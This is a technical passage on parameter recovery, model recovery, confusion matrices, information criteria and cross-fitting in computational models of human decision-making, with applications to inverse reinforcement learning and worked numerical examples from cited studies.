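Parameter recovery can be accurate overall but biased for some parameter values. *Model-based lesion mapping of cognitive control using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* simulated 60 people for every combination of four parameters in a task where people work out a sorting rule from feedback. Recovery was very accurate in general, but the method tended to underestimate medium and high sensitivity to reward and punishment. An average over all simulations can hide such bias, but a plot of recovered against true values shows it immediately. In Helzner's recovery study, the average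 bias was low, but the prior pulled high inverse temperatures down and low ones up.

The correlation also depends on how much the simulated people differ. If the errors are independent of the true values, then

r = SD(true) / √(SD(true)² + SE²)

where SD(true) is the standard deviation of the true values. Take a standard error of 0.23. If the simulated people have a standard deviation of 0.5 in β, r is 0.91. If it is 0.1, r is 0.40. The experiment measures each person equally well in both cases, so a researcher can raise r simply by simulating a wider range than real people have.

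Researchers have not agreed on what value of r counts as good recovery. In *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models*, Guo, Roelofs and Figner (2025) considered a published standard of 0.7, found that most parameters of their learning model fell below it even with clean data, and relaxed it to 0.5. By the formula above, r = 0.5 means the errors are 1.7 times as large as the differences between people. It seems better to work out beforehand how large an error would change the conclusion, as in the snack test calculation, and then compare the root-mean-square error with that.

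### Simulation-based calibration

Bayesian fitting combines a prior with the data and returns a posterior, the distribution of values that remain plausible. Software usually delivers it as a long list of random draws. Simulation-based calibration checks whether these posteriors have the right location and width:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set with that value.
3. Fit the model and count how many posterior draws fall below the true value. This count is the true value's rank.
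4. Repeat many times (Helzner used 999 simulations) and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the model code and the fitting are correct, the histogram of ranks should be flat. For any given data set, the true values that could have produced it follow the posterior distribution, so the true value is in effect one more posterior draw and is equally likely to take any rank among the others. The ranks pile up at both ends if the posteriors are too narrow, because the true value often falls outside them, and in the middle if the posteriors are too wide. A slope means the estimates are systematically too high or too low.

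The histogram can be flat even when the data contain little information. Software that ignored the data and always returned the prior would produce a flat histogram, because the true value is also drawn from the prior. Helzner found a milder case, in which the ranks were consistent with a flat histogram for every parameter of his model, but the data had barely narrowed the joint posterior for two groups of them, the agent's beliefs and utilities. A report of calibration therefore also needs to give the widths of the intervals.

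### Identifiable but not measurable

Helzner's model is close to those used in inverse reinforcement learning. An agent has beliefs about what each option will lead to and utilities for the possible outcomes, and it chooses by a softmax over expected utility. Choices depend on beliefs and utilities only through expected utility, so a change in one can largely offset a change in the other. To separate them, Helzner added lotteries with stated probabilities, where the agent's beliefs do not affect the choice, and proved that a sufficiently varied set of lotteries identifies the utilities.

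He then tested how much the lotteries helped in practice. He fixed the utility of the worst of three outcomes at 0 and that of the best at 1, so only the utility of the middle one was unknown. In each of 100 simulations, he compared fits to 50 choices without stated probabilities with fits to 25 such choices plus 25 lottery choices, using the same true parameters. The lotteries narrowed the interval for the unknown utility by 0.8% and did not significantly change its error.

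The proof is correct, but it assumes unlimited data. At the simulations' median inverse temperature of 1, an agent offered a choice between the best outcome for certain and the worst outcome for certain picks the best only 73% of the time. Twenty-five choices this noisy provide little information about an outcome in between. Helzner did not optimise the lotteries, and better ones might have been more informative. Doubling the choices without stated probabilities from 25 to 50 cut the error in the estimated inverse temperature by 27%, while replacing half of the 50 with lotteries brought no detectable gain.

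For IRL, identifiability, discussed in the previous section, is therefore necessary but not sufficient for recovering a reward function. Two environments may be enough to determine the function in principle, but the data from a realistic session may still barely constrain it.

### More choices or more people

A researcher who needs better estimates can recruit more participants or have each one make more choices. *How much data do we need to estimate computational models of decision-making?* (Beeckmans, Huycke and colleagues, 2023) compared the two options using COMPASS, a program that simulates Rescorla-Wagner learners. The simulated participants learned which of two responses went with each of two stimuli. The correct response was rewarded 80% of the time, and the pairing reversed every 40 trials. The simulations used 40 to 200 participants, with 80 to 880 trials each.

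When learning rates had a standard deviation of 0.1 across people, an 80% chance of reaching a recovery correlation of 0.5 required at least 560 trials per person. With 400 trials or fewer, the chance never exceeded 70%, however many people took part. Adding people does not make each person's estimate more accurate. If the expected correlation is below 0.5, it also makes the observed correlation less likely to exceed 0.5 by luck.

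Testing more people does help with questions about groups. Beeckmans and colleagues also simulated studies that correlate the learning rate with an outside measure, such as a questionnaire score. In these simulations, adding people and adding trials per person both raised the chance of a significant result. But when the true correlation was 0.1, a study of 200 people with 880 trials each had only a 31% chance of a significant result.

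A test of a choice rule in one person, such as the snack test, is among the more demanding tests, because adding participants cannot make up for too few choices by that person.

### More parameters

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, show that recovery can deteriorate quickly as a model gains parameters. Their participants chose between two ways of dividing payoffs with another player. The candidate utility functions had up to nine parameters, including self-interest, altruism, envy (dislike of being behind), guilt (dislike of being ahead) and exponents that let utility grow more or less than proportionally with payoffs. For each number of parameters, Stanley and colleagues took the function with the best BIC, used it to simulate 73 people making 60 choices each, and refitted the function to the simulated choices.

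| Parameters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average r | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

The functions differ in form as well as in number of parameters, and recovery was worse for the six-parameter function than for the seven-parameter one. BIC favoured the seven-parameter function overall, so the experiment measured the parameters of the model that best described the human choices rather poorly. For that model, r was 0.86 for altruism and 0.83 for self-interest, but only 0.39 and 0.37 for two of the exponents.

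Even these figures probably overstate how well the parameters can be recovered for real participants. The simulated values were spread evenly over the whole permitted range. For altruism, that range was −1 to 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.58, whereas the estimates for real participants had a standard deviation of 0.27. If the errors stay the same size, this smaller spread lowers r from 0.86 to roughly 0.6.

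Stanley and colleagues then asked whether the poor estimates were noisy or biased. They treated the values fitted to the 73 real participants as the true values, simulated new data from them, refitted the model and compared the group averages. Random errors largely cancel in an average over 73 people, but bias does not. The refitted average was almost exactly right for the altruism exponent, 0.31 standard deviations too high for the self-interest exponent, and 0.37 standard deviations too low for the exponent on comparisons with the other player. The study can therefore support some statements about people in general that it could not support about any one participant.

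A reward function in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) often has far more than nine free parameters. Even the small example with ten states and three actions had 20 that affect behaviour. Testing recovery of the full reward function is therefore at least as necessary in IRL as in a dictator game.

### Noise or an over-specified model

Poor recovery can result from noisy data or from an over-specified model, in which different parameter values produce the same behaviour. Collecting more data helps only if the problem is noise. In *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two causes by repeating their recovery tests without noise.

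In one task, people squeezed a handgrip on 60 trials for incentives between 1 cent and 20 euros. The model had parameters for sensitivity to the incentive, the cost of effort and the growth of that cost with fatigue. With realistic noise, and with each simulated person's maximum force known, the correlation between true and recovered values was about 0.9 for incentive and effort cost but only 0.5 for fatigue. Without noise, and with maximum force estimated as a fourth parameter, the correlation rose to 0.97 for fatigue and was above 0.9 for the other three. The parameters can therefore be recovered in principle, and noise is the main obstacle.

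With noise, the fatigue and effort-cost parameters still partly substituted for each other, because fatigue raises the cost of effort. When Jaffré and colleagues simulated groups that differed in one parameter, the analysis found a difference in another parameter in up to 34% of simulations for the largest groups and effects.

In their other task, people rated rewards, punishments and efforts, and made two kinds of choices among them. The model gave each item a hidden value and each kind of response its own scaling factor, which has the same role as β. Behaviour determines only the product of the value and the scaling factor, as with β and the reward scale, so the model is over-specified by construction. In 1,000 simulated people, r for the three scaling factors was 0.91, 0.57 and 0.04. The average value of each category was recovered well, with r at about 0.9, but r for the spread of values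 within a category was only 0.42 to 0.46. Recovery of the spread improved without noise but remained modest, which Jaffré and colleagues attribute to over-specification.

That conclusion is less secure than the one for the handgrip, because they removed the noise by making choices deterministic. Someone who always picks the better option behaves identically whether it is better by 1 or by 10, so making choices deterministic also removes information about the size of the difference. A cleaner check for softmax models is to keep β as it is and fit the model to the exact choice probabilities instead of simulated choices. This is equivalent to having unlimited data, so any parameter that is still not recovered is not identifiable in that experiment.

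### Stray choices

Unlike simulated people, participants do not pay attention on every trial. Guo and colleagues measured how these lapses affect parameter recovery in a learning task with 180 trials and in a task with 60 choices between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one. They ran 100 simulations of 200 people each, replaced a fraction of the choices with coin flips, and fitted the original model to the altered data.

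When coin flips replaced 5% of choices, r for the inverse temperature fell from 0.75 to 0.49 in the learning task and from 0.77 to 0.37 in the payment task. In the payment task, 5% is three choices per person, and a coin flip matches the original choice half the time, so the drop came from changing only one or two choices per person. The discount rate was hardly affected, with r going from 0.70 to 0.71.

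The example with β = 8 shows why the estimate of the inverse temperature is so sensitive to lapses. One lapse in 100 otherwise perfect choices moves the estimate from infinity to 4.6. The log-likelihood falls sharply when a person makes a choice that the model considered very improbable, and lowering β is the easiest way to reduce that drop.

One remedy is to cap the penalty. Guo and colleagues tried replacing −ln(p) with (1 − p^0.2) / 0.2, which never exceeds 5. For a choice with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the penalty falls from 9.2 to 4.2. When 5% of choices were coin flips, this raised r for the inverse temperature from 0.37 to 0.67 in the payment task. For the learning task, they list the same function under two names, with an r of 0.60 under one and 0.77 under the other. The row containing 0.77 repeats the results for data without coin flips, so 0.60 is the safer figure.

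Another remedy is to add a lapse parameter, the fraction of trials on which the person guesses, but this made recovery worse in the payment task. Even with no coin flips, r for the inverse temperature dropped from 0.77 to 0.42, and the estimated lapse rate was 8%. A person with a low β and a person who often guesses both make errors, and 60 choices were too few to tell them apart. Choices with an obvious answer, like those in the snack test, would help.

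### When the fitted model is slightly wrong

Researchers can also simulate from a model that differs slightly from the one they fit, to see which errors in the assumptions do harm.

Wilson and Collins simulated players with a side bias, a constant preference for the slot machine on the left or right. The players learned to choose between the two machines in each of ten pairs, with 50 trials per pair. A fitted model without a parameter for the bias recovered both the learning rate and the inverse temperature much less accurately than a model with one.

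Suppose β = 3 and the better option is worth 1 more than the other, but the person adds 0.5 to the value of whichever option is on the left. They choose the better option 99% of the time when it is on the left and 82% of the time when it is on the right. If it appears equally often on each side, they choose it 90% of the time overall, and fitting a model without the side bias gives β = 2.2. More data will not correct this estimate, because the model can only treat the preference for one side as noise. A recovery test that simulated players without a side bias would not reveal this error.

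The side-bias parameter, which is of no interest in itself, improved the other estimates, but the lapse parameter in the payment task made the inverse temperature harder to recover. It is hard to predict whether an added parameter will help or hinder recovery of the others, so each one needs its own recovery test.

Other errors may have little effect on the recovery correlations. Jaffré and colleagues simulated the handgrip task with a different shape for the effort-cost curve, or for the curve linking effort to force, and fitted the original model. The correlations stayed at about 0.9 for incentive and effort cost and 0.4 for fatigue. The estimates could still have shifted for everyone, because a correlation does not measure bias. Jaffré and colleagues also say that recovery would clearly fail under a sufficiently different model.

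Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario, because the real process behind behaviour is probably much more complex than any model. Recovery shows what a method could estimate if the model were true, but it is not evidence that the model is true. Suppose Alice puts off her work until the last day. A researcher could simulate hundreds of people who are optimal apart from noise, recover almost perfectly how much each of them cares about finishing, and then fit the same model to Alice and conclude that she does not care. None of the simulated people overweight the present, so their data cannot show whether Alice does. To find out whether the experiment could detect overweighting of the present, the researcher has to simulate people who do it and check whether model comparison picks the right model.

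## Model recovery

In a model recovery test for Alice, the candidates could be a person who is optimal apart from noise and a person who overweights the present. If the comparison often assigns simulated people of the second kind to the first model, the same verdict on Alice means little. The test has four steps:

1. Choose parameter values for each candidate, and simulate the exact experiment many times with each one.
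2. Fit every candidate to every simulated data set, including those that its rivals generated.
3. Pick a winner for each data set by the rule that will decide the real comparison, with the same penalty for complexity.
4. Count the winners in a table with one row for each generating model and one column for each winning model.

With five candidates and 100 data sets from each, step 2 requires 2,500 fits. The resulting shares are estimates, and a share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 data sets and 10 points with 25.

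### Confusion and inversion matrices

Dividing each count by its row total produces the confusion matrix, which gives the probability that each model is selected, given the model that generated the data. If recovery is perfect, the diagonal contains ones and every other cell is zero.

With human data, the researcher knows the winner and wants to know the generating model. The inversion matrix holds these reverse probabilities, which follow from Bayes' rule:

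P(A generated | A won) = P(A won | A generated) · P(A) / Σₘ P(A won | m generated) · P(m)

The sum runs over all candidate models m, and P(m) is the prior probability that m generates people's behaviour. If the priors are equal, they cancel, and each cell of the inversion matrix is the corresponding confusion-matrix cell divided by its column total.

Suppose an IRL researcher compares Boltzmann rationality with a model of hyperbolic discounting and gets this confusion matrix:

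| Generating model | Boltzmann wins | Hyperbolic wins |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With equal priors, when the comparison selects Boltzmann rationality, the probability that this model generated the data is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or 70%. When it selects the hyperbolic model, the corresponding probability is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or 92%. Boltzmann rationality has the higher recovery rate, but selecting it is weaker evidence because the comparison also selects it for 40% of the data sets generated by the hyperbolic model. A rule that always selected Boltzmann rationality would recover it every time but provide no evidence about which model generated the data.

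The priors matter too. If earlier research suggests that four in five people discount hyperbolically, a win for Boltzmann rationality in the model comparison raises its probability only from 20% to 37%.

### Five models of a slot-machine player

The main example in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* adds two simpler models to the three described earlier (reward learning, the choice kernel and their combination). One is random responding with a fixed preference for one machine. The other is noisy win-stay-lose-shift, which usually repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 choices between the two machines, used BIC to choose the best model, and repeated this 100 times.

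BIC selected the random responding model for all the data sets that model had generated, but when BIC selected this model, there was only a 54% probability that it had generated the data. BIC selected the combined model, which has four parameters, for only 30% of the data sets that model had generated, but when it did, there was a 97% probability that the combined model had generated the data.

These figures partly determine the missing cells. For random responding, 1 / (1 + x) = 0.54 gives x = 0.85, where x is the sum of the rates at which data sets from the other four models were misclassified as random responding. The average rate is therefore about 21%. For the combined model, the same calculation gives x = 0.01, or about one of the 400 data sets from the other models.

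Random responding won so often because many of the simulated players were very noisy. Wilson and Collins drew the inverse temperatures from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so half of the reward learners had a β below 0.7. A learner with β = 0.7 and α = 0.1 ends up choosing the better machine about 60% of the time, as does a random responder with a fixed 60% preference for it. By a rough calculation, the learning model's advantage over 1,000 choices is about 1 point of log-likelihood, while BIC's penalty for its extra parameter is equivalent to 3.5 points.

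In a second run, Wilson and Collins kept the task and models the same but added 1 to every simulated participant's inverse temperature. They found the models much easier to identify. The learner with β = 0.7 now has β = 1.7 and chooses the better machine almost three quarters of the time. The learning model's expected advantage rises to roughly 5 points, which is enough for it to be selected.

### Which people to simulate

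A single confusion matrix averages over the chosen parameter values, so it can hide large differences in recovery between them. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) shows how recovery varies with the true values for three versions of a model. When the simulated choices were very noisy, the version without free parameters was selected. When the estimate of the fullest version's extra parameter was close to zero, a simpler version was selected. This second error does little harm because the two versions make almost the same predictions when the extra parameter is almost zero.

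As with parameter recovery, it is safest to simulate data with parameter values in the range found in real people. *Human Pavlovian fear conditioning conforms to probabilistic learning* took its parameter distributions from an earlier data set with the same design. In 256 simulated experiments with 20 participants each, model comparison identified the true model 71% of the time and the true family of models 85% of the time. For the models that best fitted the new human data, the figure was at least 94%. This is reassuring, but like the 100% for random responding, it comes from a confusion matrix and covers only data that those models generated. Confidence in them also depends on how often they are selected when another model generated the data.

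Without earlier data, researchers can fit the models to their own participants and simulate from the estimates. But the estimates vary more than the true values because they also contain measurement error. If people's true β has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the standard error is 0.23, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.25. Simulated people based on these estimates will include more extreme cases than the real group, which can make the models look easier or harder to separate than they are.

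### The penalty and the number of choices

The main alternative to BIC is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 · LL

AIC adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter, whereas BIC adds ln(n), where n is the number of choices. The difference matters most for nested models, where fixing a parameter of the fuller model turns it into the simpler one.

The snack test compares two nested models: the softmax rule with fixed values, which has two free numbers, and a rival with a separate β for each pair, which has three. Let the rival's simulated person choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 75%, as in the earlier example. Standard large-sample approximations then give these recovery rates:

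| Choices per pair | BIC: softmax recovered | BIC: rival recovered | AIC: softmax recovered | AIC: rival recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 96% | 17% | 84% | 40% |
| 100 | 98% | 45% | 84% | 80% |
| 400 | 99% | 97% | 84% | over 99% |

With 100 choices per pair and equal priors, when the softmax rule wins the comparison, the probability that it generated the data is 64% under BIC and 81% under AIC. When the rival wins, the probability that the rival generated the data is 96% under BIC and 84% under AIC. With only 25 choices per pair, a softmax win under BIC raises the probability of the softmax rule from 50% to just 54%, so it is almost no evidence for that rule.

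AIC recovers the softmax rule at most 84% of the time, because the extra parameter always improves the fit a little by chance. In large samples, twice the improvement in log-likelihood exceeds AIC's 2-point penalty for that parameter in 16% of data sets, however many choices each contains. BIC's error rate falls as the number of choices grows, because its penalty grows too.

Simulations of visual memory in *mixtur*, a paper on a software package, show the same trade-off. The simpler model allows for imprecise memories and guesses, and the fuller one adds a probability of reporting the wrong item. With 500 trials, AIC recovered the simpler model in 92.8% of data sets and the fuller one in 87.8%. BIC recovered the simpler model in 99.7% and the fuller one in 77.6%. AIC therefore chose the fuller model for 7.2% of the data sets that the simpler one generated. This is about half of 16%, as theory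 predicts when the extra parameter cannot go below zero.

The paper also points out that the simpler of two nested models can only win by a small margin. The fuller model always fits at least as well, so if it has one extra parameter, the simpler model can lead by at most 2 points under AIC, or 6.2 under BIC with 500 trials. The fuller model's lead has no such limit. A researcher who requires a lead of 10 BIC points could therefore never select the simpler model in this experiment. In IRL tests the standard assumption is often the simpler model, so such a threshold would make it impossible to confirm.

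Model recovery can help researchers choose a criterion for comparing models. For a proposed study of walking, *The Consistency of Prior Movements Shapes Locomotor Use-Dependent Learning* compared AIC with BIC on simulated data and found that BIC distinguished the two models less well. Researchers should choose the criterion before they see the human results, because otherwise they can pick the one that favours the model they prefer.

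Model recovery is still necessary when models are compared on held-out data, even though this method needs no explicit complexity penalty. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) simulated people searching a series of maps, fitted the candidate models to six maps and scored their predictions on two more. The model that predicted best was not always the one that had generated the choices.

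Model recovery needs particular care when experiments are very short. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs when interacting with AI, each person completed only 10 trials per task. The recovery test also used 10 trials per simulated person, to establish which models could be told apart with that much data. With 25 simulations per model, the recovery rates were uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points.

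Ignoring such limits can mislead a field for years. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary*, reanalysed an influential study and its replications, which had supported the view that visual memory stores an item perfectly or not at all. They found that in several experiments the original data and comparison metrics could not properly distinguish models based on this view from models in which memory strength varies continuously. Under conditions that could distinguish them, the continuous models did better.

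### One person or a whole group

Model recovery simulations should compare models at the same level, individual or group, as the study's conclusion. In *How the self-concept structures social role learning*, Garcia-Arch, Sabio-Albert and colleagues (2025) ran 200 simulations for each of five models of how people learn what a social role requires, and report a perfect confusion matrix. Its cells, however, contain exceedance probabilities, which measure how likely it is that a model is the most common one in a group.

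A group result can be nearly certain even when many individual results are wrong. Suppose the true model won 120 of 200 participants' data sets and one rival won the other 80. If each win is counted as certain, the true model's exceedance probability is about 0.998, even though the comparison misclassified 40% of participants. The matrix from Garcia-Arch and colleagues therefore supports statements about which model is most common (a later section covers group-level selection), but it does not show that the method can classify an individual participant.

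*Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* simulated groups of 15 people using parameters fitted to human data, then compared the models at group level, as in its main analysis. Both AIC and BIC consistently favoured the model that had generated the data. IRL usually tries to infer what one person wants, so testing its assumptions often requires recovery rates for individuals rather than groups.

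### Two recent recovery tests

In the two-step task, a person makes a first choice that usually leads to one of two second-stage states, then makes a second choice that may earn money. The chances of winning drift over time. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* found that adding response times helped to measure how much people plan ahead. With 200 trials, it raised the correlation between true and recovered values from 0.61 to 0.90. With choices alone, it took about 1,000 trials to reach 0.82.

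Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, hoped that response times would also help to separate models of learning. Their full model had three processes that change how strongly past outcomes count. One was driven by surprise and the other two by gradual forgetting, one for chosen options and one for unchosen options. Three reduced models each left out one of these processes, and a fifth model used ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers drew parameters evenly from the whole range allowed in fitting and simulated 23 data sets per model.

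The comparison always recovered the reinforcement learning model, but it often attributed data simulated from the full model to a reduced version that lacked either surprise or the forgetting of chosen options. Switching between AIC and BIC made little difference. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues attribute the confusion to the fact that the full model contains all the rules of the reduced models. This explains why the full model can imitate the reduced ones, but not why a reduced model would fit data generated partly by a process it lacks.

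The confusion is especially puzzling because the parameters for those two processes had recovery correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. If the fitting procedure can distinguish strong forgetting from moderate forgetting, it should usually distinguish moderate forgetting from none. Wilson and Collins list bugs in the code among the causes of a poor confusion matrix, so the code seems worth checking.

On the human data, BIC favoured the two reduced versions, while AIC favoured the full model for an estimated 70% of participants. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues chose the full model on the grounds that data sets simulated from it were often attributed to other models. This makes the BIC result weak evidence against the full model, but it isn't evidence for the model. The AIC result is a better reason to choose it, because if every participant had followed a reduced version, AIC should have picked the full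 model for at most about one in six. The researchers also repeated the analysis with the two reduced versions and got similar results.

Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026) had much better recovery in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*. Their 96 participants memorised melodies made from six notes. They compared five models of how people describe a melody. One stored repeated notes, one stored whole passages, and one used a fixed grammar of musical operations. The other two added libraries of reusable patterns to that grammar. One had a single library, and the other had one library for the current melody and another for all melodies. To test recovery, they fitted every model to the participants' data, simulated data using parameter values from the fitted range, and applied the same selection rule as in the main analysis.

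| Model | Own data sets won |
|---|---|
| Two libraries | 98% |
| One library | 88% |
| Fixed grammar | 73% |
| Stored passages | 72% |
| Repeated notes | 68% |

The results look worse in the inversion matrix. When the two-library model won, the probability that it had generated the data was 76%, but for the one-library model it was only 55%. The one-library model's column in the confusion matrix must therefore sum to 0.88 / 0.55 = 1.60, with 0.88 from its own data and 0.72 from other models' data. The two-library model contributed only 0.02 of that 0.72, so the three simplest models must have lost an average of 23% of their data sets to the one-library model. The main text describes the opposite error, with simpler models winning on one-library data, but both the supplement and these figures indicate that the one-library model won too often.

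BIC did little to prevent this. Storing repeated notes and storing passages are both special cases of the one-library model, but all three models have the same number of parameters. Their average scores show that BIC penalized each by the same amount, about 24 points, with no extra penalty for the one-library model's greater flexibility.

The two-library model was the best fit for 53 of the 96 participants. The 76% figure applies if all five models are equally common. If half of all people followed the two-library model and the rest were evenly divided among the other four, about 93% of the people it fit best would actually have followed it.

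The two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether the better recovery came from using fitted parameter values. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues compared versions of one model that differed by a single process, while Zhou and colleagues compared models that represent melodies in quite different ways. A choice among six notes can also carry up to 2.6 bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two options. Repeating the 2025 test with values fitted to its participants would show how much the range of parameter values mattered.

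### A model outside the set

All these confidence figures assume that one of the candidate models generated the data. In the earlier comparison, Boltzmann rationality wins 95% of its own data sets and 40% of the hyperbolic model's, so a win gives 70% confidence that it generated the data. Suppose there is also a third kind of person, perhaps someone who plans only two steps ahead, and Boltzmann rationality wins 90% of the data sets from such people. If all three kinds are equally common, a win gives 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40 + 0.90), or 42% confidence. Even a perfect two-model matrix would not reveal this, because it contains no simulations of the third kind of person.

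A researcher can at least add rows for people who follow none of the candidate models. This requires a way to simulate them, but not to fit them. The biased planners that Chan and colleagues simulated would be a good start for IRL, since each changes one part of the standard assumption. If Boltzmann rationality regularly fits one planner's data best, the experiment cannot rule out that planner as an alternative. The next section covers a more systematic way to identify such mimicry, which is to cross-fit models that have first been fitted to real data.

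Automated searches could also add models to the candidate set. *auto-psych* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose cognitive models and design experiments to test them. To test whether it could find a model it had not started with, the researchers removed one from the initial set, generated responses from it and measured how closely the best proposal matched it. They concluded that the system can reliably find matching models, but it did better with deliberately implausible models of human psychology, possibly because those were simpler. If so, the search is least reliable for complicated processes, which researchers are most likely to have left out of their own lists.

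## Measuring how well one model can imitate another

A confusion matrix counts how often the wrong model wins, but it does not show whether more data would help. Sometimes more data will, sometimes only different choices will, and sometimes nothing can. The answer depends on the kind of mimicry:

- Exact equivalence means that two models predict the same behaviour in every possible experiment. No choice data can separate causal entropy maximisation from the economists' model with hidden, Gumbel-distributed bonuses.
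- Equivalence on the tested choices means that the models differ, but not in this experiment. Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation agree on all one-off choices and can disagree on sequences.
- Near-equivalence means that the predictions differ in this experiment, but by too little to detect with the available sample. More choices would separate the noisy slot-machine learner from the random responder with a fixed preference.

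### Two discount curves

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone discounts hyperbolically, so that a reward delayed by d days keeps 1/(1 + k·d) of its value, or exponentially, so that it keeps γᵈ. If the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.05, an exponential curve with γ of about 0.96 matches theirs at 10 days.

| Delay in days | Hyperbolic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
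| 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

If every choice is between $100 in 10 days and a smaller amount today, the $100 is worth $67 today under both models. They predict the same choice probabilities whatever the smaller amount, so collecting more of these choices would not help tell them apart. At a 5-day delay, the two models give different values for the $100, but the difference is less than $2. At a 60-day delay, the values are $25 and $9.

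Using only 60-day delays would not work either. With γ at about 0.977, the exponential curve also gives $25 at 60 days. It then values $100 in 10 days at $79, which is $12 too high, but the researcher won't notice the error without asking about 10-day delays. Comparing against one fixed version of the rival model can therefore make the experiment look more informative than it is. The rival has to be refitted each time, because its parameters will be fitted to whatever choices the person makes.

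### Cross-fitting

Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap*, built this refitting into a procedure called the parametric bootstrap cross-fitting method. McArthur and Humphries (2019), in *Multi-model mimicry for model selection according to generalised goodness-of-fit criteria*, set out its steps, which for two models A and B come to this:

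1. Draw a new data set of the same size from the observed data, with replacement, so that some observations appear twice and others not at all.
2. Fit A and B to this resampled data set.
3. Simulate one data set from the fitted A and one from the fitted B.
4. Fit both models to both simulated data sets, and record how much better A fits than B in each.
5. Repeat many times. This gives one distribution of differences for data that A generated and another for data that B generated.
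6. Fit both models to the real data, and see under which distribution the observed difference is more likely.

In 1970, Williams proposed an earlier method that simulated only from the best-fitting version of each model, and suggested ten simulations because computers were slow. Resampling makes the result less dependent on one set of estimates. In a learning task, however, resampling single trials would scramble their order, which learning depends on, so the researcher would have to resample larger units or skip resampling.

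The discounting example shows what the two distributions can look like. Suppose the person makes 100 choices at each of two delays, always between $100 later and an amount today that is nearly as attractive. Let β be 0.1 per dollar, and suppose the researcher knows this. The choices then measure the value of the $100 at each delay with a standard error of about $2. A rough calculation gives the following leads for the hyperbolic model, in points of log-likelihood:

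| Delays tested | Average lead, hyperbolic data | Average lead, exponential data | Standard deviation | Wrong model fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 days | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.7 | 36% |
| 10 and 60 days | 15 | −14 | about 5 | under 1% |

With delays of 5 and 10 days, the distributions overlap almost completely. If the hyperbolic model leads by 0.5 points on the real data, its probability rises only from 50% to 62%. Cutting the error rate from 36% to 5% would take about 2,200 choices at each delay.

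With delays of 10 and 60 days, however, the same lead of 0.5 is more than two standard deviations from what either model would produce, which suggests that the person follows neither. McArthur and Humphries trace this interpretation back to Williams. A difference that is likely under both models is too little evidence to choose between them, whereas one that is unlikely under both casts doubt on the two models.

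In this example the two distributions are nearly mirror images around zero, so cross-fitting picks the same model as a plain comparison of fit. The two methods can pick different models when the distributions are not mirror images. Suppose a flexible model leads by 3 points on average on its own data and by 1 point on its rival's data, with similar spreads. An observed lead of 1.5 points then favours the rival, because it is closer to 1 than to 3, even though the flexible model fits better.

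### Where the simulated people come from

The steps above are for the data-informed version, in which the simulated people resemble the participant. In the data-uninformed version, the researcher draws each parameter's values at random from a preset range, without using the participant's data.

In *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method*, Schultheis and Naidu (2014) compared the data-informed and data-uninformed versions on three formulas for the probability of remembering something after time t: (1 + t)⁻ᵃ, (b + t)⁻ᵃ and (1 + b·t)⁻ᵃ. They generated data from each formula in 54 situations, which varied in noise, number of data points, number of simulations and thoroughness of fitting. The data-informed version rarely identified the right formula more often than simply choosing the best fit did, and frequently did worse. The data-uninformed version consistently did better.

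A likely reason is that the first formula is a special case of the other two, with b = 1. When it generates the data, fitting the other two gives b close to 1, and new data simulated from those fits look like data from the first formula. The distributions nearly coincide, so we can't use the observed difference to choose between the formulas.

The test also favoured the data-uninformed version, because Schultheis and Naidu drew the true parameters uniformly from the models' ranges, just as that version does. Real participants' parameters are unlikely to be spread so evenly, so drawing values from earlier studies of similar people seems a reasonable compromise, as in model recovery. The data-informed version may still be useful for the narrower question of whether data from someone like a given participant could distinguish the models at all.

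### Landscaping

Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004), in *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data*, developed a closely related method called landscaping. They simulated 1,000 data sets from one model, with parameters drawn from across its range. They fitted both this model and a second one to each data set and plotted one log-likelihood against the other. Each data set is a point, and a diagonal line marks equal fit. They made another plot with data simulated from the second model. The CPM library, a software package for computational modelling, includes a worked example that runs this analysis alongside a confusion matrix.

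Navarro and colleagues applied landscaping to forgetting curves, which raise much the same problem as discount curves. They compared four models: an exponential curve, a hyperbolic curve, a more flexible variant of the exponential, and a sum of two exponentials plus a constant. The designs of 16 published studies gave them 25 combinations of delays and sample sizes, and they judged that 12 of the combinations were unlikely to separate any two of the four models easily.

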